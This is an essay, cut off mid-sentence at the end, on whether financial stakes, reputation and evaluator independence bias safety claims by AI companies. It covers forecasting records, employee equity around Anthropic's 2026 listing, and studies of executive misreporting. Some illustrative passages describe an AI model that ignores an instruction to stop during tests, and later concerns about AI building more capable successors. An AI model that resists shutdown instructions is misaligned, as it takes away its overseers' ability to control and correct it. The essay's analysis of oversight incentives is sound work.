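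Like the brokerage houses, an AI company that employs safety researchers has a product to sell and is in a boom. The comparison isn't exact, since some safety teams hire people for their willingness to find fault. But brokerage houses could check their analysts' forecasts against earnings every quarter, and they still rewarded optimism. A researcher's estimate that catastrophe is unlikely can almost never be checked this way, so her employer has much more freedom to reward whatever it likes.

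### How forecasts about AI have fared

People who make forecasts about AI now have something like a public record. The largest early source is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. On the questions resolved so far, its superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

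Their results on AI were much worse than that suggests. On four questions about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups instead overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than anyone had achieved by 2024.

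Newer surveys cover more people and more kinds of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most were fairly junior, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a standing panel of experts estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the best known of these, the Riemann hypothesis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

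| What people forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
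| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk rating to "high" in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 30% | Yes |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2% | about 0.6% |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 (LEAP) | 10% | Yes, 2026 |

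More recent forecasts have gone out of date even faster. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

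Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He reckoned that anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

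The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes prominent people look much worse than Todd's analysis does. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code. The ledger records only the "loudest" claims, which are likely to be the most extreme, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd asked how far off people were, so an executive who does badly in the ledger can still do well in Todd's analysis.

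Counting the many underestimates as separate failures would also be a mistake, because a dozen of them may come from one wrong assumption about how fast AI improves. If AI improves faster than expected, it exceeds the forecasts for mathematics, hacking and revenue together. If forecasters give one event a 10% chance and it happens, that alone is weak evidence that they were wrong. The case that forecasters were too cautious rests on the same error recurring across different surveys and years.

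There is some evidence that keeping score makes people's predictions more accurate. The forecasting researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. Superforecasters continued to guess too low. Todd says that he corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Both samples are small, and neither included a comparison group that received no scores.

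EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. Stated probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. A good record elsewhere may therefore not carry over to AI risk, as happened with the superforecasters, who had the best record in the world on geopolitics but did worst on AI.

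Most of these questions are about what AI can do, and someone can underestimate AI's abilities without understating its dangers. The closest thing to a safety claim in the table is OpenAI's risk rating, which forecasters thought would probably not rise. OpenAI assigns that rating to its own models, so it also decided the answer to the forecasting question.

### A clean record and rare disasters

If a company says of each model it releases that a serious accident is very unlikely, it takes many releases without an accident before its record is good evidence for the claim. If each release carried a 5% chance of a serious accident, the chance of n releases in a row without one would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. Ruling out a 5% rate with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 releases without an accident. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995.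 A developer that releases a model every month would need about five years to rule out the 5% rate and 25 years to rule out the 1% rate.

Ten clean releases are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 26% per release, though most people would consider ten a solid record. This calculation also assumes that the releases are independent, but the same team uses similar tests on each model. A flaw in those tests would affect all of its claims, so 59 releases may provide much less evidence than 59 independent trials. Models also become more capable over time, so a good record with earlier models is poor evidence about later ones.

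Reputation also tends to favour the wrong person when failures are rare. Imagine two reviewers who each assess 50 releases that all carry a 1% risk. One says 1% every time and the other says zero. There is a 61% chance that no release fails, which would give the reviewer who said zero a perfect record. If one release does fail, their total Brier scores are 0.985 and 1, where lower is better, so the reviewer who said 1% scores only slightly better. An audience would probably judge the other reviewer more harshly than that after a failure, but most of the time there would be no failure.

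If a researcher warns that a model is dangerous and the company fixes it, no accident occurs, and her warning looks like a false alarm. To be scored fairly, she would have to say what will happen *if* the company releases the model unchanged, and the record would have to leave out cases where the company didn't do so. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which is about forecasting by AI systems, lists such conditional forecasts first among its unsolved problems. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but nobody yet knows how well they do on other kinds.

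A track record would be of little use for judging claims about extinction, even after a very long wait. In one Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people explored why they disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which the worried group put at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but if 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that will favour the sceptics by only about five to four. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two colleagues accept that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

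### Who rewards alarm, and who rewards reassurance?

When people can't tell from outcomes who was right, a speaker's reputation depends more on what the audience wanted to hear. People who speak about AI have several audiences, which want to hear different things.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht argues that frightening test results attract attention. Journalists, founders and social media users like to hear about new and scary things a model can do, and care much less about how often it does them. A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that appears in 50%. Developers can benefit too, because a model that might help a hacker sounds powerful. An evaluator who wants attention therefore has a reason to look for dramatic abilities and neglect how a model usually behaves.

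Leicht expects publishing alarming results to damage evaluators in the end, because if the company releases the model anyway and nothing happens, sceptics can say that the evaluators cried wolf. He doesn't accuse them of lying. He suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and should state whether the worry concerns the current model or later ones. People could then check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

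Other audiences, such as businesses about to give a model access to their files, want to hear that the model is safe, and an employer that needs such customers has a reason to promote people who can say so. After a researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also said it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks".

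The 2025 forecasting survey offers a little evidence on which incentive is stronger. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests, because high scores would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason their forecasts were too low. The companies were more willing to publish high scores than these respondents expected, which fits Leicht's view that developers don't mind looking dangerous in this way.

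Both arguments could easily be right about different kinds of claim. A company gains from news that its model can do something alarming, and also from news that its safeguards control the danger. If so, concern for reputation would lead it to overstate the model's abilities and understate the remaining risk. The understatement would be harder to catch, because outsiders can hardly check the remaining risk.

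### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of public figures attacked the company's reputation for safety in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

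The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, points out that the signatories rarely agree about AI, and that they include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

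One criticism of Anthropic is that it earned trust by warning about AI and then used that trust to sell AI. Other critics had made similar complaints. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". The signatory Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argues that leaders of AI companies admit to a sizable chance of destroying humanity and defend themselves by saying that they can race more safely than their competitors. Such a defence depends on a company's reputation for relative safety.

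Some of the charges can be checked. The organisers say that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. But the claim that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", like Amodei's "not all that high", gives no probability or date. The signatories put their names at stake, but no future event will clearly show that they were wrong. A few of them also run or helped found other AI companies, and may gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers.

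The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, a record. Investors may have rejected the criticism, or they may have believed it and expected the company to make money regardless. Either way, the sale is a poor measure of the statement's effect, because trading began only a day later. Any response from customers and recruits will take longer.

### What a usable record needs

Readers can hold an author accountable for a claim only if it includes a date, a number and a rule for deciding the outcome. The rule needs more care than people expect. Some LEAP panellists gave low odds of an early Millennium Prize solution because at least two years must pass between publication of a proof and any award. They may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded, while others were forecasting when the problem would be solved. A reader who sees only the 10% forecast can't tell which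 event it refers to.

The record also has to include failures. If 100 commentators each make five predictions that are no better than coin flips, about three of them will get all five right, and those three are the ones people will hear about. Registering forecasts beforehand prevents this, and AI Futures Project invites people to do so in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, after its staff found the exercise useful in 2025. Todd published his own misses. He had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

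Whoever keeps the record should announce the scoring rule in advance and publish the size of everyone's errors. A ranking with one winner would recreate a contest that rewards exaggeration. It would also help to score claims about AI separately, because the superforecasters' success on other subjects was a poor guide to their accuracy on AI.

An AI company could meet all of these conditions by including forecasts of near misses in its next risk report and naming an outside body to decide whether they happened. For example, it could give a 15% chance that one of its models will break into an outside system during a test before the end of 2027. But if only one company published such forecasts, critics could point to its errors while its rivals went on describing their risk as "low", so few companies are likely to volunteer unless their customers, investors or regulators ask for the same from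 everyone.

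## Does owning shares in an AI company lead people to understate its risks?

Most people who make safety claims inside an AI company own part of it. The share price can fall if a release is delayed, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about a danger, but it can also fall after an accident, which gives them a reason to get the danger fixed. Which reason is stronger depends largely on when they can sell their shares and whether anyone is likely to find out what they knew.

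### From a finding to a share price

Technology companies usually pay skilled staff partly in equity. This includes restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Both vest over time, meaning that employees earn them gradually, often over several years, and lose the rest if they leave. While a company is private, employees can sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. A stock listing gives the shares a public price, but insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing when they can't sell.

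Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how much money can be involved. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If that total includes the seven founders, whose shares were worth about $140 billion at the offering price, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million.

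Anthropic's founders and employees can't sell all their shares at once. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares become available in batches over the following year. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' lock-up can last a full year. Bad news before they can sell would cost all of them money. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

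Suppose an engineer with $1 million in company shares finds that a new AI model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. She reports it, and the company delays the release by three months. Some customers go to a rival, and the share price falls by 3%. Her report has cost her $30,000, and it would have cost someone with $17 million in shares $510,000. In the scoring-rule model, a stake of only $10,000 was enough to lower a risk estimate by five percentage points.

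She could also lose money by saying nothing. Suppose releasing the model unfixed carries a 10% chance of an accident that halves the share price a year later. If she still owns her shares then, silence costs her $50,000 on average, so she does better by reporting. If she can sell before then, silence costs her nothing. US law forbids employees of a listed company to trade on important nonpublic information, which should stop her from selling once she knows of a serious flaw. The law does much less to stop an engineer from selling if she has deliberately avoided looking for flaws.

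Owning shares gives an employee more reason to warn colleagues about a flaw than to warn the public. An internal report may get the flaw fixed before it hurts the share price, while a public warning can lower the price the same day. A company where many employees own shares could therefore be frank about risk in internal meetings but reassuring in what it publishes.

### What a promise to give the shares away changes

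All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. Each owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One founder, Chris Olah, leads the company's research into how its models work internally, so people who do safety research hold some of the largest stakes, as do people who sell the product.

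At the offering price, each stake was worth about $20 billion. A founder who keeps his pledge will have about $4 billion left, and a 10% fall in the share price will still cost him $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion. He presumably cares about the charities' loss too, since he made the pledge. The pledge cuts his private interest in the share price by four-fifths, but it may hardly change his total interest. He can also back out, because Anthropic described the pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

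Giving to a good cause may even make it easier to misrepresent the facts. *Cheating for the Cause* (Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang, 2020) compared fixed pay with pay for performance in an experiment on people working for organisations with a social mission. The results fit the theory that people who misreport for a cause find it harder to think of themselves as kind and honest if they also profit personally. A founder who has promised away most of his fortune would feel less of that discomfort. The experiment did not involve billionaires or AI, so it is only a reason to doubt that a pledge removes the bias.

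About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a donation scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving employees. If a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million in shares, charities stand to receive $4 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce that by $400,000. For an employee who cares as much about the donation as about her own money, the scheme makes the share price four times as important.

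A founder could remove most of the conflict by selling their shares, once the lock-up allows it, and giving away the cash. They wouldn't have to give up their say in the company. Anthropic's founders vote together through a special share, and each stays in that arrangement as long as they keep 2% of the shares they had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

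### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024, nearly everyone at AI companies received a large part of their pay in equity, including the people responsible for warning about risks. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so anyone who gave a warning risked losing a huge sum. A post on an AI safety forum that year proposed that the companies pay their risk evaluators in cash instead.

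One reader replied that there was a case for paying evaluators in equity, so that they had as much to lose as their colleagues. An evaluator's warning would then be a costly signal, which colleagues couldn't easily dismiss because an insincere person wouldn't risk shrinking her own wealth. Colleagues might also feel more loyalty to an evaluator paid on the same terms, and be less inclined to see her as a member of a rival safety camp. The reader still favoured cash, and would have preferred equity only if sure that every evaluator was incorruptible.

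Another reader thought that the evaluator should estimate the risk and the company should then do what it had said beforehand it would do at that level of risk, regardless of how loyal she seems or how much she gave up to give the warning. The first reader agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that way in practice.

Evaluators who own shares may raise more credible alarms but report fewer of the real flaws, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw. Evaluators with shares report 60% of the real flaws and raise false alarms about 2% of the sound models. Evaluators on cash pay report 95% of the real flaws but, having less to lose, raise false alarms about 10% of the sound models. A shareholder's alarm is then right 77% of the time, compared with 51% for an evaluator on cash pay. But the shareholders miss 40% of the flaws, while the others miss 5%.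 If checking a false alarm takes a few weeks and missing a real flaw could mean a disaster, the company should prefer evaluators on cash pay, even though their alarms are less reliable.

Owning shares also adds credibility only to a person's warnings, because a warning could lower the value of her shares. Reassurance costs her nothing, so her shares make her less believable when she says that a model is safe. Most of the overall ratings in AI companies' risk reports are reassurances of this kind.

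Some readers worried about the expense. One estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, and that replacing the equity of a thousand such people would cost an extra $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff assess risks. Replacing the equity of a team of 50 would cost about $28 million a year, equal to 0.2% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but even ten times that cost would be affordable.

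The company would find it harder to match in cash what the shares might later be worth. Investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in Anthropic's last private funding round in the spring of 2026, and $83 in November. An evaluator who took cash instead of shares in the spring would have missed a gain of 41% in about six months. The company would also have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator, and people would find it harder to move between those jobs and others.

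The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to take equity when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* he wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company and with its shares losing value, but that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. When a reader asked why he was taking equity, he answered that there was too much money at stake to turn it down casually. He said he might give some of it away, and that he also cared about freedom, security and supporting a family. He planned to accept the equity and give it up later if that seemed better.

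Carlsmith also pointed out that a salary can bias people, because someone who needs it may avoid annoying her employer. He distinguished replacing safety staff's equity with the same amount in cash from expecting them to turn down equity and get nothing in return. The second policy would make safety jobs pay far less than jobs improving the models' abilities, so strong researchers who care about both safety and money would have more reason to take the higher-paying jobs.

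His openness helps readers to allow for his conflict, but neither they nor he can tell how large the allowance should be.

### What happened when executives held shares and options

No study seems to compare the risk estimates of AI researchers who own shares with those of similar researchers who don't. The nearest evidence comes from company accounts, where executives make claims about their own firm's health that they sometimes have to restate later.

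Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that firms were more likely to misreport when the value of the chief executive's stock options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no significant link for shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payouts, or salary and bonus. They attribute this to options limiting what the executive can lose if someone discovers the misreporting.

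For example, suppose a firm's shares trade at $100. If the firm inflates its accounts, the price is equally likely to rise to $130 or, if this is discovered, fall to $50. Someone who owns a share loses $10 on average. Someone with an option to buy at $100 makes $30 half the time and nothing otherwise, and so gains $15 on average even though the expected share price falls.

Kedia (2003), in *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, examined 224 firms that announced restatements because of accounting irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002. In the five years before a large negative restatement, firms had given their top executives about 50% more options than firms of similar size in the same industry. Restatements were also about twice as common in the fifth of firms that granted the most options as in the fifth that granted the fewest. Burns and Kedia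 (2008), in *Executive option exercises and financial misreporting*, found that executives at restating firms had exercised 20% to 60% more options than their counterparts at other firms.

These are correlations, and options may not explain all of the misreporting. Kedia noted that firms with negative restatements tended to be growing faster and to be shorter of money than comparison firms, and either could tempt executives to make the accounts look better. Harris and Bromiley (2005) also found more misrepresentation where options made up a high proportion of the chief executive's pay, but they found more at firms doing worse than the rest of their industry too.

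Researchers also disagree about which stock options encourage executives to misreport. Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, blamed large holdings of options already worth a lot. Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008), in *CEOs on the Edge*, blamed options worthless at the current share price. They also found that chief executives who owned more shares were less likely to manipulate earnings.

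Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, tried to explain the mixed results. They separated how much an executive gains when the share price rises from how much he gains when it becomes more volatile. When they considered both together, only the second predicted misreporting, however they ran the comparison. Ordinary shares reward an executive for inflating the price, but he also loses money if he is caught and the price crashes, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Armstrong and colleagues cite an estimate that firms lose 38% of their market value on average as a result of enforcement by the US securities regulator.

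This looks like good news for Anthropic, since options make up less than 1% of the founders' holdings that Lichtenberg lists, but it may not apply to safety claims. Owning shares deters an executive from misreporting only if he is likely to be caught. Someone who inflates revenue has to get past the auditors and then explain next year's figures. A researcher who believes a risk is 5% but says it is 1% will probably never be contradicted, so she can benefit from a higher share price with little fear that it will crash. Ordinary shares could well reward her for understating the risk, even though they didn't predict misreporting in company accounts.

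Shares can also resemble options when an accident could do more damage than the company is worth, because the company, like Shavell's electricity company, could not pay for the rest. Some economists make a similar argument about bank shareholders, who collect the profits from risky lending but bear only part of the losses.

The financial crisis of 2008 tested whether large shareholdings make bank CEOs careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, studied just under 100 banks. They found some evidence that banks did worse in the crisis if their CEO's incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests, and no evidence that these banks did better. Banks that paid their CEOs more in options did no worse than others. The CEOs hadn't sold shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered extremely large losses.

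If bank chief executives had seen the financial crisis coming, they would presumably have sold their shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives' incentives couldn't be blamed. But Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers made about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, so they could lose heavily on their remaining shares and still come out far ahead. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, a study of 14 large US institutions, mostly supports Bebchuk's view.

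On either reading, an AI executive's decision to keep his shares is weak evidence that his risk estimates are right. He may sincerely believe them, as many of the bank chiefs seem to have believed in their banks.

Clawback rules are meant to recover the money afterwards. Since late 2023, companies listed in the US have had to take back excess incentive pay that executives received because of accounts that later needed restating, even if the executives were not at fault. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2012) studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily and found that they restated their accounts less often afterwards. A later study by the same researchers found that such companies had shifted towards other ways of making their earnings look better, such as cutting research spending. Restatements may also have fallen partly because executives became more reluctant to make them. In an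 experiment by Jonathan Pyzoha (2015), financial executives were less willing to restate accounts when doing so would cost them more of their own pay.

A clawback for safety claims would need an equivalent of the financial restatement, and none exists. No standard defines when a rating of "low" was wrong in the way that accounting standards define what counts as revenue. If a company's own correction triggered the clawback, executives would have an additional reason not to correct anything.

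### Who spoke out, and about what

The threat of losing equity can stop people from criticising a company at all. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he stood to lose about $1.7 million. After press reports about the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and it released nearly all of them from the promise. According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, Kokotajlo and eight other current and former employees then published an open letter in June accusing the company of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence.

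Secret agreements that stop people from speaking do more harm to the public than ordinary share ownership. Listeners can at least discount a reassuring claim from a shareholder, but they don't know a claim is missing when an agreement has kept someone from making it.

Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led the company to defend its safeguards. He left after four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but said neither company was acting responsibly. Because the two companies are rivals, only his criticism of OpenAI went against his financial interest.

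Coxon could have had both the shares and the audience if he had waited two more months. He didn't wait, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

Two researchers who remained at Anthropic publicly supported him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM reports that Hubinger said the risk from current models was low. He was worried that AI systems building ever better successors would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, gave no number but wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned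 they are".

These statements would be hard to explain if equity simply made people play down danger, because senior employees usually own the most shares and the company was about to list. But a warning about future AI does little to reduce the value of those shares. It applies to every developer, it supports Anthropic's argument that careful companies need to be at the front, and it can make the technology sound valuable. Some people dismissed the warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of the share sales. Whatever the motive, investors paid $83 a share two months later, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected.

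A finding that the model now on sale is dangerous would cost the company much more. It could stop a release, send customers to competitors and help people who want to sue. Equity should therefore distort claims about current products more than claims about future ones, and the two halves of Hubinger's statement fit that pattern. But his statement would look the same if he were reporting exactly what he believes, and METR's reviewers also judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

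Coxon had no Anthropic shares to protect when he spoke, yet he made much the same distinction between present and future. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to later. This suggests that people can be milder about the present than about the future for reasons other than equity, though one man's view can't settle the question.

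Employees have also called for a slowdown that would apply to every company. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. An employee who owns shares loses less from a rule that also binds her employer's rivals than from a warning that stops only her employer. There is no way to count the employees who kept concerns about a particular model to themselves.

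Equity may also change who joins a company. Anthropic's early employees mostly came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. If shares worth millions attract people who care less about safety, the company's overall judgment could become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind.

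### Redesigning the stake

The table compares the alternatives using the engineer with $1 million in shares. It shows which choice leaves her better off on average, and by how much. As before, reporting the flaw makes the company fix it and costs her 3% of the value of her shares, while an accident would halve the share price.

| How the company pays her | If the chance of an accident is 10% | If it is 1% |
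|---|---|---|
| Shares she can sell before any accident | Silence, by $30,000 | Silence, by $30,000 |
| The same, with a one-in-four chance that the company claws back the whole $1 million after an accident | Silence, by $5,000 | Silence, by $27,500 |
| Shares she has to keep until the danger has passed | Reporting, by $20,000 | Silence, by $25,000 |
| Shares she has to keep, and which become worthless after an accident | Reporting, by $70,000 | Silence, by $20,000 |
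| Cash, or shares she sold before starting the assessment | No difference | No difference |

The numbers are invented, but many others would give the same pattern in the last column, because the cost of a delay is certain and an accident is not. Here, an engineer who has to keep her shares is better off reporting only if the chance of an accident is above 6%. A 1% chance of a catastrophe is far too high for the public, but she would still be better off not reporting it.

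The company can make her wait either to own the shares or to sell them, and the choice affects how freely she can speak. If it delays vesting, she loses the shares when she resigns or is dismissed, so her employer can use them to discourage her from speaking out. If she owns the shares but can't sell them yet, she can leave and speak freely while still sharing in any later loss. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* recommends the second approach for bank executives, who would have to keep their shares for two to four years after leaving office. This rule would suit AI company executives better than risk evaluators, because executives make the decisions that cause or prevent accidents, and some accidents will come to light within a few years.

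Readers of the 2024 proposal suggested more ambitious designs. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely improved the world. Someone would have to decide when that had happened, and the owners would want an early verdict. Another reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. But few people can afford to work for years without pay, and those who can might have a funder with other aims. Neither design would help with extinction, because no one would be left to lose the money.

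Paying people in cash instead of shares removes the incentive that shares give them to understate risks, though it doesn't reward accuracy. It also makes other incentives cheaper, because a modest bonus for well-calibrated forecasts of near misses would no longer have to outweigh a large shareholding.

Selling shares has a similar effect, as long as the evaluator sells them before she learns anything, but it can't remove every conflict. Holden Karnofsky, who works on reducing AI risk and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that full divestment was her decision, that her shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran even if she sold them all. The listing has weakened the point about voting rights, because a founder can now give up 98% of her shares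 and still help to control the company. The conflict created by the marriage remains, and an evaluator on cash pay has a similar one because her employer can still dismiss her. A company could reduce that conflict by promising her a year or two of salary if it removes her after she warns about a risk.

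## Can an evaluator be trusted when the company chooses, pays or admits it?

A company can dismiss an employee who gives it an unwelcome risk estimate, which is one reason to use an outside evaluator. But the company may choose the evaluator, pay for the work, and control which models and documents the evaluator sees. Any of these can make a published finding milder than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it is true.

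### How honest people soften a finding

A fee can sway an evaluator most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a model ignores an instruction to stop in 3 of 1,000 test runs, and nobody knows why. An evaluator could truthfully call this "rare" or "unexplained". A long report involves dozens of such choices. An evaluator who hopes the company will hire her again may pick the word that favors the company each time and believe she is being fair.

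The choice of evaluator can bias what the public reads even if money affects nobody's judgment. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that a competent, honest evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. If the company hires one evaluator and publishes whatever she writes, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If it hires three who work independently and publishes only the report it likes best, the chance rises to 66%. A company that has to publish every report can still hire whoever was mildest last time, and evaluators will notice that mild reports get them hired.

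A company's control over access affects even evaluators who take no money from it. Suppose an evaluator expects to catch one serious flaw a year for the next five years, as long as the company keeps letting her in. If publishing one harsh sentence has a 20% chance of ending her access, she would catch one fewer flaw on average, so she might cut the sentence for the sake of safety, even if the company never threatens her. Restricted access also limits what she can discover. If she sees only the company's written report, she can find holes in its reasoning, but she will probably miss facts the company left out.

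### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such pressures matter, and can be reduced, comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

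Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent its readings to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

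Nobody involved thought the audit system worked. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new arrangement, which differed from the old one in four ways:

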